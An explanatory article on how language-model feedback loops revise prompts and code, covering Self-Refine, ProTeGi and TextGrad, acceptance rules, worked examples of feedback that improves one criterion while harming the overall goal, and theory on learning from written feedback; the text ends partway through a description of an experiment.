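# Why written feedback can improve one criterion and still miss the overall goal when language models revise prompts and code

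## How does a language model improve a prompt or a program by following written feedback?

A large language model is a program that takes text as input and produces text as output. The input, or prompt, usually contains instructions as well as a question, and the wording of the instructions can change how well the model does its task. People find good instructions largely by trial and error. Since 2023, researchers have built systems in which language models do part of this work. One model call produces a written criticism of a text, another rewrites the text to address the criticism, and a script repeats the two steps. The text may be a prompt, a program, an answer to a single question, or the standing instructions of an AI agent (a model that works through many steps with tools).

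Whatever its kind, the text under revision is the draft. One round of revision has five steps:

1. The script runs the draft. It gives the prompt to a model along with some sample questions, or executes the program on some inputs.
2. A scorer turns the results into a number or a verdict. The scorer may be a set of tests, a dataset with known answers or a model acting as judge.
3. A critic, which is a model call or a tool, states in words what is wrong with the draft and what to change.
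4. An editor, which is another model call, rewrites the draft in the light of that feedback.
5. An acceptance rule decides whether the rewrite replaces the old draft. Then the next round begins.

### One prompt, one round

*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) includes a real example of one round of revision, in which the task is to detect lies in a dataset of 4,000 public statements. An engineer quickly wrote the first prompt, which told the model to use the context and any other details supplied, and to answer Yes if the statement was a lie and No if it wasn't. The model misclassified a statement by a Republican senator from Texas, who had told an audience at Liberty University that small businesses were closing in record numbers. The dataset labels the statement a lie, so the correct answer was Yes, but the model answered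 No. After reading the prompt and the error, the critic wrote that the prompt didn't account for the speaker's potential biases or agenda. The editor then wrote a new prompt: "Determine if the statement is true (Yes) or false (No)", based on the context, the sources and the speaker's potential biases.

The rewrite follows the critic's reasonable request by adding bias to the list, but it also swaps the meaning of the two answers. Yes used to mean "a lie" and now means "true", while the answer key still counts Yes as a lie. If a model followed the new instruction exactly, the scorer would mark its correct judgements as errors. Comparing the two prompts' scores on other statements from the dataset would very likely expose the swap. A loop without this comparison would carry the swap into the next round.

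A little notation makes this easier to state. Let $x_t$ be the draft after $t$ rounds and $g_t$ the feedback on it. The draft should meet several criteria, $c_1$ to $c_n$, where $c_i(x)$ measures how well a draft $x$ meets criterion $i$. For the prompt above, $c_1$ could be attention to the speaker's bias and $c_2$ agreement with the answer key about what Yes means; the rewrite raised $c_1$ and ruined $c_2$. The overall goal $J(x)$ is how well the draft serves the user as a whole, including by criteria that nobody measures. The scorer reports $S(x)$, a stand-in for $J(x)$ that seldom covers all of it. One round is then

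$$g_t = \text{Critic}(x_t, \text{results of } x_t), \qquad x' = \text{Editor}(x_t, g_t),$$

and the acceptance rule sets $x_{t+1}$ to either $x'$ or $x_t$.

### What words add to a score

An editor can learn from a score how well a draft did, but not which part to change. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, call this kind of signal non-directional and note that methods relying on it have to search for improvements. For example, OPRO, a 2023 method, shows a model a list of earlier prompts with their scores, and the model has to guess what would score higher.

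Criticism in words can name the fault and the remedy. In an example from Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, a function adds up the numbers from 1 to n one at a time. A timer would show only that it is slow. The critic wrote that the function was slow because it used brute force, and suggested the formula n(n+1)/2; the editor replaced the loop with a single line. The feedback direction, meaning the kind of change that the feedback asks for, is plain here: same result, less computation. (The new function also has a new name, so any program that called the old one would need a change as well.)

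Specific feedback helps more on some tasks than on others. Madaan and colleagues compared criticism that named a specific fault with generic advice, such as "Improve the efficiency of the code", and with rewriting without feedback. When ChatGPT had to reverse the sentiment of a passage, it scored 43.2 with specific criticism, 31.2 with generic advice and 0 with no feedback. When it had to make programs faster, it scored 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8, and its first drafts scored 23.9. Specific criticism therefore improved the programs by only 3.6 points over the first drafts, compared with 0.9 points for rewriting without feedback.

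### Where the criticism comes from

A model can critique its own draft without any other resources, but it has the same blind spots as when it wrote the draft. On school mathematics problems, ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, and its score rose by only 0.2 points. Madaan and colleagues found gains of more than 5 points on the same task when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong.

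A stronger model can also criticise the work of a weaker one. *How to Auto-optimize Prompts for Domain Tasks?* (2025) describes this as the typical arrangement in prompt optimisation. It appeals to developers because they pay for the expensive model once, to revise the prompt, and then run the cheap model with the better prompt.

For programs, much of the evidence comes from running tests. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) gave a critic the programming problem, the code and the results of a few local tests, and told it to explain each failure without writing a corrected version. The editor worked from both the observed test results and the critic's explanation, which was the model's guess at the cause. The researchers then submitted the final code to LeetCode, a programming exercise site whose private test cases neither the critic nor the editor saw during revision. After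 five rounds, GPT-4o's code passed all of these hidden tests on 36% of the hard problems, compared with 23% for its first attempts.

Some critics don't use a language model. A compiler, a database engine or a formal solver applies fixed rules and returns an error message that the editor can read, and the same draft always gets the same message. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call a check a "verifier" only if it is guaranteed to be sound, and use "judge" for trained or prompted models without that guarantee. Their survey of 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 reports that almost every new system of this kind now ties its criticism to an external signal, such as execution, retrieval or a solver, and that papers on unaided self-correction have become rare. They connect this shift to earlier evidence that models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside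 feedback.

### Self-Refine, ProTeGi and TextGrad

Self-Refine, released in March 2023, is the simplest of the well-known feedback loops. One model writes a first version, criticises it and rewrites it, with a different instruction for each step. Each request for a rewrite includes all earlier versions and criticism, so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The loop ran for at most four rounds, and its output was the last version. Across seven tasks, the revised outputs beat the first drafts by about 20 percentage points on average, and most of the improvement came in the first rounds. In code optimisation, the score rose from 22.0 to 27.0 after one round, 27.9 after two and 28.8 after three.

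ProTeGi, the system of Pryzant and colleagues, followed in May 2023. It revises prompts, which have to work on many questions instead of one. It also introduced the term "textual gradient" for written feedback that, by analogy with calculus, gives the direction in which to change a draft. In each round, the system tries a prompt on 64 examples and sorts the errors into groups of four. For each group, the critic gives four reasons why the prompt could have failed. The editor writes one new prompt per reason, and a further call paraphrases each new prompt twice, so each group yields twelve candidates. The system samples eight candidates per parent prompt and estimates their scores on random examples, using more examples for the promising candidates. The best four go into the next round. On four classification tasks, the final prompts scored 15.3% higher on average than the engineers' originals.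 The test sets held only 150 examples each, and the paper presents the work as a preliminary case study.

TextGrad, from 2024, extended the idea to systems in which several model calls feed one another. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2025) later published the work in the journal *Nature* under the title *Optimizing generative AI by backpropagating language model feedback*. The smallest case has two calls:

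$$\text{answer} = \text{LLM}(\text{prompt} + \text{question}), \qquad \text{evaluation} = \text{LLM}(\text{evaluation instruction} + \text{answer}).$$

The evaluation concerns the answer, but the developer wants to change the prompt that produced it. TextGrad therefore uses one model call to suggest how the answer should change to get a better evaluation. A second call receives the prompt, the answer and the criticism of the answer, and suggests how the prompt should change. A third call rewrites the prompt. In a larger system, TextGrad works backwards from the final output, using at most one extra model call for each link between steps. If several later calls used the same piece of text, TextGrad collects the criticism of that text from all of them. If a batch contains several examples, TextGrad joins their criticisms end to end and includes them all in the call that rewrites the prompt.

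Revision from written feedback is modeled on the training of neural networks. In training, a loss measures the error, a gradient gives the direction each parameter should move, and an update step moves the parameters. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) dispute that written feedback behaves like a gradient, but they clearly set out the correspondence between the two processes, and the lie-detection round fits that correspondence.

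| Training a neural network | Revising a draft | The lie-detection prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The draft $x_t$ | The instruction to the model |
| Loss | Question, answer and correct answer set side by side, or a model's evaluation | The model answered No; the key has Yes |
| Gradient | The feedback $g_t$ | The prompt ignores the speaker's bias |
| Update step | The editor's rewrite | A new prompt that mentions bias |
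| Step size | No exact counterpart: the editor decides how much to rewrite | The editor also swapped Yes and No |

The last row matters in practice. A programmer who trains a network sets the step size in advance, whereas Pryzant and colleagues let the model choose how large an edit to make. The editor's instructions are often brief. *STEVE* (2026), a paper on making such loops more stable, reproduces the wording for a TextGrad-style editor. These instructions contain the role of the text, the text itself, the feedback and a request for only the improved text. The feedback identifies what was wrong with the old draft, but the editor has to infer what was right and should stay. TextGrad lets the developer add constraints in plain language, such as a fixed format for the last line, although Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that models follow them less reliably as more are added.

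The edits that improve a prompt can be quite ordinary. In one task, GPT-3.5 counted objects in a description, starting with a prompt that included instructions to think step by step and give the answer in a set format. Revisions based on feedback from GPT-4o added instructions to list each item with its quantity, add up the quantities and check the total. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9%.

### Naive and validated acceptance

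Melcer and colleagues distinguish two acceptance rules. Under naive acceptance every rewrite replaces the old draft, so $x_{t+1} = x'$ whatever the rewrite did. Under validated acceptance the script first scores the rewrite on held-out examples, which played no part in the criticism:

$$x_{t+1} = \begin{cases} x' & \text{if } S(x') \ge S(x_t) \\ x_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Published versions differ in whether they accept a rewrite that leaves the score unchanged. Melcer and colleagues accept a rewrite only if it raises the score.

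Revised prompts have to be tested on new examples because an editor could address the critic's feedback by writing the answers to a few failed questions into the prompt. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) takes the usual precaution of splitting the 100 to 300 examples available for optimisation, using half to find errors and the other half to choose among the rewrites. It uses a separate test set only to evaluate the final prompt.

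Self-Refine mostly accepts each revision without checking whether it is better than the last. But Madaan and colleagues noticed that when a good answer needs several qualities, as in inventing acronyms, one quality could improve from round to round while another declined. For such tasks, they had the model score each quality separately and used the scores to choose among the versions. In TextGrad, Yuksekgonul and colleagues revised prompts over twelve rounds, testing each new prompt on a validation set and keeping it only if it did better than the last. Their sample code for revising a single answer accepts every new version, because there is no answer key to check it against.

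ProTeGi scores its candidates and keeps the best, but the candidates are all new prompts and don't include the parent. *SPLICE* (2026), which proposes a different search over prompts, points out that this can lose a strong parent. If all the children are worse than the parent, the best of them still goes forward.

Validation requires extra model runs in every round, and it catches only problems that $S$ measures. That would be enough in the lie-detection example, since swapped answers directly affect the score.

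### Present use

Ren and colleagues sort current prompt-revision methods by the signal they use: a bare score, a critique, selection within a population of prompts, or a textual gradient. The categories overlap, as in GEPA, which combines written reflection with evolutionary search. According to Ren and colleagues, critiques allow targeted and readable edits but can be noisy, and a draft revised on critiques alone may drift.

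Coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex routinely run a program, read the errors and revise the code, but few agent systems are themselves designed with automated methods. Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, cite a 2025 survey in which only 9% of agent systems used any automated design, even simple prompt tuning with a model's help. People wrote and adjusted the rest by hand. Nie and colleagues attribute the low figure to choices that an engineer has to make before any loop can start, including which parts of the system the editor may change and how many past attempts it can see.

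## What does it mean for feedback to be right about one criterion and insufficient for the whole goal?

In the lie-detection example, the editor swapped the meanings of Yes and No, which the critic hadn't asked for. A loop can also fail without such a mistake. The critic names a real fault and the editor fixes it as asked, but after many rounds the draft still isn't what the user wanted.

Two definitions make this precise. Feedback $g_t$ that addresses criterion $i$ is *locally meaningful* at the draft $x_t$ if following it tends to improve that criterion:

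$$\mathbb{E}\big[c_i(x') \mid x' \text{ follows } g_t\big] > c_i(x_t).$$

The definition uses an expectation because the same editor can write a different text each time. It covers one criterion and one step from one draft. "Give more detail" may be locally meaningful for a two-line reply but useless for a two-page one.

For the second definition, let $J^*$ be the lowest level of the overall goal that the user would accept, and $T$ the number of rounds that the developer can afford. The feedback is *globally insufficient* if the editor follows it in every round and the loop still never gets there:

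$$J(x_t) < J^* \quad \text{for } t = 0, 1, \dots, T.$$

Feedback is insufficient for the whole goal if the revision loop makes the draft worse, or improves it for a while and then stops short. Whether feedback is sufficient also depends on the rest of the loop, since the same comments might be enough with a different first draft or acceptance rule.

"Right about one criterion" and "insufficient for the whole goal" are descriptions, not established technical terms, but the literature contains some closely related ideas. *Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers* separates directional from non-directional feedback, and treats directional feedback as a generalisation of the information in a derivative. But feedback can give a clear direction that is wrong for the goal. *Feedback Descent* (2025) comes closer when it describes written feedback as suggesting plausible directions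 that are approximate and sometimes contradict one another. In its example, a drawing of an animal needs a more defined horn. A small edit to the horn will probably improve the picture, provided that it preserves the overall structure. That condition is easy to meet in a drawing, where the horn occupies its own corner, but harder to meet in a prompt, where all the instructions affect the same reply.

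### A support prompt that improves on average

Suppose a company has a model answer customers' questions about refunds, and two automatic checks examine each reply. One tests whether the reply is complete, the other whether it is short enough. Under the first prompt, 60% of replies pass the completeness check, 80% pass the length check and 50% pass both. The critic reads the failed replies and writes "add the refund conditions", and the editor revises the prompt accordingly. Now 90% of replies are complete, 55% are short enough and 45% are both.

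| Out of 100 replies | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and short enough | 50 | 45 |
| Complete but too long | 10 | 45 |
| Short enough but incomplete | 30 | 10 |
| Incomplete and too long | 10 | 0 |
| Average of the two pass rates | 70% | 72.5% |

The feedback was right about one criterion, since completeness rose by 30 points. The average of the two checks also rose, so a developer who watched only the average would keep the new prompt. But joint success, the share of replies that pass both checks, fell by five points.

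The two pass rates alone don't determine joint success. If the rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, joint success can lie anywhere between $\max(0,\, p_1 + p_2 - 1)$ and the smaller of the two. That range was 40% to 60% before the edit and 45% to 55% after it. The new pass rates are therefore compatible with a joint success of 55%, which would have been an improvement. The actual figure is 45%, the lowest possible, because every reply that fails one check passes the other.

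Researchers who study how well models follow instructions report both kinds of figure. *MDP-GRPO* (2026), on training models to meet several constraints at once, calls them the soft and the hard success rate. Let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if reply $i$ meets its constraint $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, with $N$ replies and $C_i$ constraints on reply $i$. Then

$$\text{soft} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{C_i}\sum_{j=1}^{C_i} s_{ij}, \qquad \text{hard} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{C_i} s_{ij}.$$

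The product is 1 only when the reply meets every constraint, so a reply that misses one constraint fails as a whole. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports that models that meet individual constraints 45% of the time may complete only 12% of whole tasks. The paper treats the whole-task rate as the one that matters in deployment.

The size of the gap depends on whether failures on different criteria occur in the same outputs. If a model met each constraint independently with probability $q$, it would meet $k$ of them together with probability $q^k$. *ComplexIF* (2026) tested this on 14 models. The average share of models that solved a task was 33.5% with one constraint, 21.7% with two and 13.7% with three. Every model did better than independence predicts, by about 3 points at two constraints and 6 at three. The paper attributes this to some tasks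 being hard for every constraint in them, which concentrates the failures in those tasks. The support prompt's failures also overlap before the edit, when independence would give 48% joint success and the prompt achieves 50%. After the edit, independence would give 49.5% and the prompt achieves 45%, because the added text makes the same replies complete but too long. An edit can therefore lower joint success by spreading failures across more replies, so that fewer replies fail both criteria but more fail one.

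Some evidence from real prompts suggests that a new instruction can displace old ones. When *ConInstruct* (2025) added a constraint that conflicted with an existing one, models met the original constraints significantly less often. They were also more likely to obey the new constraint when it came later in the instruction. A loop that appends each fix to the end of the prompt would therefore tend to favour the latest feedback.

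### False feedback, ignored feedback and noise

A disappointing round can have other causes, and a developer needs to tell them apart because they call for different repairs.

| What went wrong | Did the editor do what the feedback asked? | Did the criterion it addressed improve? |
|---|---|---|
| The feedback was false | Yes | No |
| The editor ignored the feedback | No | Usually not |
| The score varied by chance | Either | The apparent change vanishes on repeated scoring |
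| The feedback was locally meaningful but globally insufficient | Yes | Yes, and the overall goal remains out of reach |

False feedback names a fault that isn't there or a remedy that doesn't help. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that a model acting as judge may favour its own outputs, rank A above B, B above C and C above A, or give different verdicts on the same text when asked twice. Another survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, cites evidence that self-correction without outside feedback can make answers worse, although it keeps some value when the model rechecks explicit constraints instead of open-ended reasoning. A word limit is one such constraint. In the support example, the critic was right that the refund conditions were missing, so a more accurate critic would have written the same comment.

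*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) isolates the case in which the editor doesn't use good feedback. In the experiment, a model answered a question. If the answer was wrong, a feedback model that had the correct answer, and the full solution where one existed, explained the error without revealing the correct answer. The first model then tried again, up to ten times. Across nine tasks, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, models from early 2025 improved quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On the mathematics problems, even the best models remained 15 to 25% below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to the same one or two wrong options.

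The researchers sorted the remaining errors into resistance to clear and accurate feedback, faults in the feedback itself, and other problems such as ambiguous questions. Resistance accounted for most of the errors from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, the strongest model they tested. The design suits this question because each problem has a single criterion, a correct answer, and the loop stops as soon as the model meets it, so no second criterion can suffer. This also means the experiment cannot detect cases where a model follows every comment but ruins something else.

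Chance is harder to exclude than it looks. *p1* (2026) splits the variance of scores into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(\text{score} \mid \text{prompt})\big]}_{\text{among responses to one prompt}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{score} \mid \text{prompt}]\big)}_{\text{among prompts}}.$$

Prompt optimisation works when the second part is large enough relative to the first. More test questions don't always help. If different questions favour different prompts, adding more of them brings the prompts' average scores closer together, so the second part shrinks too.

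The support example treats its percentages as exact. If they came from 100 replies per prompt, the drop from 50% to 45% could easily be noise, since the standard error of the difference would be about seven points. The company would need roughly 800 replies per prompt for a five-point gap to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. But noise cannot explain every failure. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) examined consecutive revisions in about 20,000 records of prompts, questions and outcomes. Whether an edit helped or hurt depended systematically on the kind of edit and the kind of task, across several optimisers and models.

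### Correct advice with opposite outcomes

The support example shows one bad step. A second invented example, with numbers small enough to check by hand, follows a draft over two steps. Suppose a draft has two adjustable features, $x$ and $y$, and two criteria:

$$c_1 = x - 2y, \qquad c_2 = y - 2x.$$

The overall score is the lower of the two criterion scores, $J = \min(c_1, c_2)$. The draft starts at $(0, 0)$, where both criteria and $J$ are zero, and each piece of feedback moves one feature by 1.

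| Feedback | Draft $(x, y)$ | $c_1$ | $c_2$ | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $(0, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Raise $x$", to improve $c_1$ | $(1, 0)$ | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| "Raise $y$", to improve $c_2$ | $(1, 1)$ | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each comment is true. Raising $x$ lifts $c_1$ from 0 to 1, and raising $y$ then lifts $c_2$ from −2 to −1. After both steps, both criteria are lower than at the start. If the critic keeps alternating the two comments, each one still improves the criterion it addresses, but $J$ falls by 1 with every pair of comments.

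From the same start, the critic could have given different advice.

| Feedback | Draft $(x, y)$ | $c_1$ | $c_2$ | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $(0, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Lower $y$", to improve $c_1$ | $(0, -1)$ | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| "Lower $x$", to improve $c_2$ | $(-1, -1)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These comments are equally true, criterion by criterion, and they end at $J = 1$. A check on whether each comment improves its own criterion would pass all four. The difference lies in the side effects. "Raise $x$" gains 1 on $c_1$ and costs 2 on $c_2$, while "lower $y$" gains 2 and costs only 1. A critic that reports on one criterion at a time leaves out the half of this information that the editor needs. (Numerical optimisers have a partial remedy for such clashes, which projects conflicting gradients away from each other.)

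Validated acceptance doesn't fix the loop. A rule that rejects any fall in $J$ rejects "raise $x$", which would take $J$ to −2, and "lower $y$", which would take it to −1. The other two single steps from the start also lower $J$, so the draft stays at 0. Although the rule measures the overall goal perfectly, it blocks the good route along with the bad one. If the editor lowers both features in one rewrite, the draft goes straight to $(-1, -1)$ and the rule accepts it. Raising both together would lead to $(1, 1)$, which the rule would correctly reject.

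The average of the two criteria happens to work better here. It equals $-(x+y)/2$, so "raise $x$" lowers it to −0.5 and "lower $y$" raises it to 0.5. A rule based on the average would reject the first edit and accept the second. In the support example, though, the average was higher for a prompt that served fewer customers. Whether a drop in joint performance is harmful or a step toward the goal depends on later edits, which a rule that evaluates only the next edit can't take into account.

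### What would guarantee that feedback is enough?

In both examples the reader can see $J$. A loop usually sees only comments. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, ask when an agent can learn to do well from words alone. In each round, their agent takes an action $A_t$, which in a revision loop would be a draft. It receives written feedback, and it earns a reward $r^*(A_t)$ between 0 and 1 that it never sees. Its regret over $T$ rounds is the total reward it missed:

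$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(\max_a r^*(a) - \mathbb{E}[r^*(A_t)]\Big).$$

If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

The agent reasons about hypotheses, which are written descriptions of the problem complete enough to determine the reward and feedback for every action. For a film recommender, a hypothesis could be a description of one user's taste. To rule hypotheses out, the agent uses a *hypothesis verifier*, a function that takes an action, the feedback on it and a hypothesis, and returns 0 if they are consistent or a penalty of up to 1 if they aren't. Xu and colleagues illustrate it with a coin that lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5. The agent bets on heads and receives the feedback "match", which rules out 0 but not 0.1 or 0.5. As with a unit test, passing shows only that nothing observed so far contradicts the hypothesis,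 which may still be false.

The less the agent learns from each comment, the harder the problem is. Xu and colleagues measure this with the *transfer eluder dimension*. An action's reward is still uncertain if two hypotheses both fit the feedback on all earlier actions but disagree about that reward by more than a small margin. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each action's reward is still uncertain when the agent reaches it. A small dimension means that the agent can learn the rewards from a few comments.

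In their main example, a hidden solution has $L$ reasoning steps, each chosen from $|\mathcal{S}|$ options, and only a fully correct solution earns the reward. The last column below gives values for 10 options and 5 steps, ignoring constant factors.

| Feedback on an attempted solution | Order of the dimension | 10 options, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are correct | $\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert^L$ | 100,000 |
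| Position of the first wrong step | $\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert L$ | 50 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | $L$ | 5 |
| The full correct solution | constant | 1 |

Xu and colleagues also give an algorithm, HELiX, that keeps every hypothesis still consistent with the feedback. If one action is best under all of them, HELiX takes it. Otherwise it tries the action with the highest reward that any surviving hypothesis allows. They prove that, up to logarithmic factors,

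$$\text{Regret}(T) \lesssim T^{3/4}\,(\log N)^{1/4}\sqrt{\dim_{TE}},$$

where $N$ measures the number of meaningfully different hypotheses and $\dim_{TE}$ is the transfer eluder dimension. The guaranteed average loss therefore falls as $T^{-1/4}$, and halving it takes about sixteen times as many rounds. Under stronger conditions on the verifier the bound improves to the order of $\sqrt{T}$, and four times as many rounds suffice.

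The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- Given a hypothesis, the agent can work out the reward of any action.
- The agent has a hypothesis verifier.
- The feedback is unbiased, which means that on average no other hypothesis fits it better than the true one does.

The true hypothesis also has to be among those the agent considers. Researchers testing HELiX on Battleship checked ten games by hand and found the true hypothesis among the model's candidates at about 96% of the steps. In both Battleship and Minesweeper, HELiX beat a model that proposed one hypothesis and one move at a time, but it used roughly four times as many tokens.

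Ordinary revision loops look more like the weaker player, since they commit to one explanation of the feedback and act on it. Xu and colleagues conjecture that this greedy approach has no general guarantee, because it may not take the actions that would show that explanation is wrong.

### Feedback about only part of the reward

Another example from Xu and colleagues can be adapted to show what happens when feedback leaves something out. The agent has to find a hidden string of $L$ zeros and ones, and only the exact string earns the reward. With the reward alone, the agent could need up to $2^L$ guesses. If the feedback marks every digit right or wrong, the agent can work out the whole string from one guess, and the dimension is 1.

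If the feedback no longer marks the last digit and nothing else changes, all three assumptions still hold, because the remaining marks are true, the verifier works and the agent knows how the reward depends on the string. But two strings that differ only in the last digit now fit every comment the agent will ever receive, and a different guess earns the reward for each string. The dimension becomes infinite, and the regret bound no longer limits regret. After one round, the agent has all the other digits right but still has to guess the last one. Averaged over the two possible strings, it loses at least half of the available reward in every round, however long it continues.

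In this example, unbiased feedback and a sound verifier aren't enough. Xu and colleagues have a condition that rules such gaps out, which they call *discriminative* feedback. For any other hypothesis $\eta'$, any action $a$ and some constant $C_F$, it requires

$$|r_\eta(a) - r_{\eta'}(a)|^2 \le C_F\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(a, o, \eta') - \ell_\eta^{\min}(a)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the hypothesis that produces the feedback $o$, $\ell$ is the verifier's penalty and $\ell_\eta^{\min}$ is the lowest average penalty that any hypothesis can get on that feedback. In words, if two hypotheses disagree about the reward of an action, the feedback on that action has to tell them apart. Under this condition, learning from language is no harder than learning from the reward itself, as measured by the dimension. For the missing digit, the left side can be 1 while the right side is 0.

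The support critic has the same kind of gap if it comments only on completeness. Every comment it makes is consistent with the company wanting complete replies and also with the company wanting complete replies under 80 words. More comments about completeness won't show which of the two the company wants.

Feedback can cover every criterion and still not show how to weigh them against each other. Xu and colleagues discuss problems in which the agent sees a separate score for each objective, but those scores may not show how much each objective matters to the user. Their discussion therefore separates this case from discriminative feedback, although a summary table in the same appendix marks it as discriminative. The classification evidently depends on whether the agent already knows how to combine the scores. If a company reports only 90% on completeness and 55% on length, the revision loop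 has no basis for deciding whether that result is better than 60% and 80%.

A problem can have infinite dimension and still be trivial if the feedback states the best action, because the agent can take that action without learning what the others are worth. Xu and colleagues therefore say that their measure gives no lower bound on difficulty.

A small error in the agent's idea of the reward does limited damage. If the error is at most $\delta$ for any action, the regret bound grows by a term of order $\delta T$, so the possible loss per round stays proportional to $\delta$ and doesn't shrink over time. A scorer that omits part of the goal creates an error of this kind. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), which studies how to choose a language model to suit a user, similarly finds that misleading remarks raise its regret bound only additively, while informative ones lower it. That analysis judges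 how informative a remark is by a single fixed objective. If that objective is $J$, "raise $x$" would presumably count as misleading, even though it is true about $c_1$.

The theory explains failure by missing information, but in the example with $x$ and $y$, the editor is also limited in the changes it can make. The critic mentions both criteria, and an agent of the kind Xu and colleagues study may take any action in the next round, so it could jump to $(-1, -1)$ once it understood the two formulas. The editor can't make that jump because it changes one thing per comment and rejects every change that causes a temporary loss.

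*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) studies goals made up of hidden requirements that must all be met. Its algorithm, TRACE, treats a comment such as "I wanted something from the 90s" as a proposed requirement. It generates several outputs that satisfy this requirement and those already adopted, and adopts the new one only if no further feedback contradicts the set. On a film-recommendation task, TRACE succeeded in 90% of runs, compared with 23% for the best variant that adopted each named requirement immediately. When the researchers replaced about half of the named requirements with wrong ones, the success rates fell to 60% and 8%.

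TRACE was tested on 50 travel-planning requests, with two models writing the plans. With Qwen3-4B, a small model, the system adopted all the user's stated requirements in 84% of runs, but only 16% of the final plans passed every check. So in at least 68% of runs, the system had the complete list of requirements and the plan still failed. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it adopted all the requirements in 86% of runs, and 90% of the plans passed.

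## Does written feedback behave like a gradient?

If a comment on a draft worked like the gradient of the overall goal, a small enough edit in the direction the comment suggests would improve the draft, and the failures in the invented examples would be much harder to produce. The term "textual gradient", taken from calculus, suggests that written feedback works this way. Mathematics can identify the conditions this requires, and experiments can test whether it is true of written feedback.

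### What a gradient guarantees

Take a score $J(x)$ that depends on numerical parameters $x$. Its gradient $\nabla J(x)$ lists the slope of the score in each parameter. If the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, a step of size $\eta$ along it satisfies

$$J\big(x + \eta \nabla J(x)\big) \;\ge\; J(x) + \eta\Big(1 - \frac{L\eta}{2}\Big)\lVert\nabla J(x)\rVert^2.$$

The added term is positive for every $\eta$ between 0 and $2/L$ unless the gradient is zero, so any small enough step raises the score. A large step can lower it. If $J = -x^2$ and $x$ starts at 1, the gradient is −2 and $L$ is 2. A step of size 0.1 moves $x$ to 0.8 and raises the score from −1 to −0.64. A step of size 1.5 moves $x$ to −2 and lowers the score to −4.

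The guarantee also covers any other direction $v$ less than 90 degrees from the gradient, where the inner product $\nabla J \cdot v$ is positive. In the earlier example with two features, $c_1 = x - 2y$ has gradient $(1, -2)$ and $c_2 = y - 2x$ has gradient $(-2, 1)$. The edit "raise $x$" has direction $(1, 0)$, so its inner products with the two gradients are 1 and −2. Someone with both gradients would therefore know before making the edit that it would lower the second criterion.

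Gradients can also be added. If one training example's gradient would raise a parameter by 3 and another's would lower it by 1, their sum would raise it by 2.

### What text lacks

Text has no exact counterpart to any of these operations. The editor chooses the step size, and Melcer and colleagues implement "addition" by joining comments end to end. "Give more detail" followed by "be brief" doesn't cancel out, so the editor has to guess how much weight each request deserves. Kang and Yoganarasimhan (2025) point out in *TextBO* that text has no inner product, so there is no measure of the direction or magnitude of a change. For example, nobody can calculate the angle between "mention the speaker's bias" and "keep the meaning of Yes".

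The size of the editor's changes can vary a lot between rounds. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) counted how many of a prompt's five sections changed in each round. The editor rewrote an average of 4.3 sections in the first round and 1.3 in the next two, although no one had set it to make smaller changes. From the second round on, the editor also received a report of which examples its last edit had fixed or broken. The report doesn't seem to explain the drop. In a small follow-up on a legal task, with five runs per condition, editors without the report changed 1.6 sections in the second round, compared with 2.0 for editors with it.

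A gradient also shrinks as the error shrinks. If a network trained on squared error already gets an example exactly right, that example contributes a gradient of zero. A critic's feedback doesn't automatically vanish when the answer is right, and *STEVE* gives an example from a prompt with 74.1% accuracy. One update based on a question the model had got wrong raised accuracy to 88.9%, while one based on a question it had got right lowered accuracy to 38.5%. The damage was much smaller in full runs that used only correctly answered examples. Accuracy on counting objects fell from 77.9% to 76.1%, and accuracy on school mathematics barely changed.

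### Training on wrong answers

These differences might not matter if feedback still behaved roughly like a gradient. Melcer and colleagues tested this in December 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early that year. They used three datasets:

- GPQA Diamond, 198 expert-level science questions
- Web of Lies, logic puzzles about who is lying
- Multistep Arithmetic, problems with invented mathematical operators

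Each run started from a simple prompt, such as "Answer the given multiple choice question", and revised it over ten rounds, using three of 30 training questions in each. The researchers ran each configuration 30 times with naive acceptance but, because of the cost, only five times with validated acceptance, which tested three candidate prompts per round on 50 further questions. Even so, the published experiments used about $42,500 worth of tokens.

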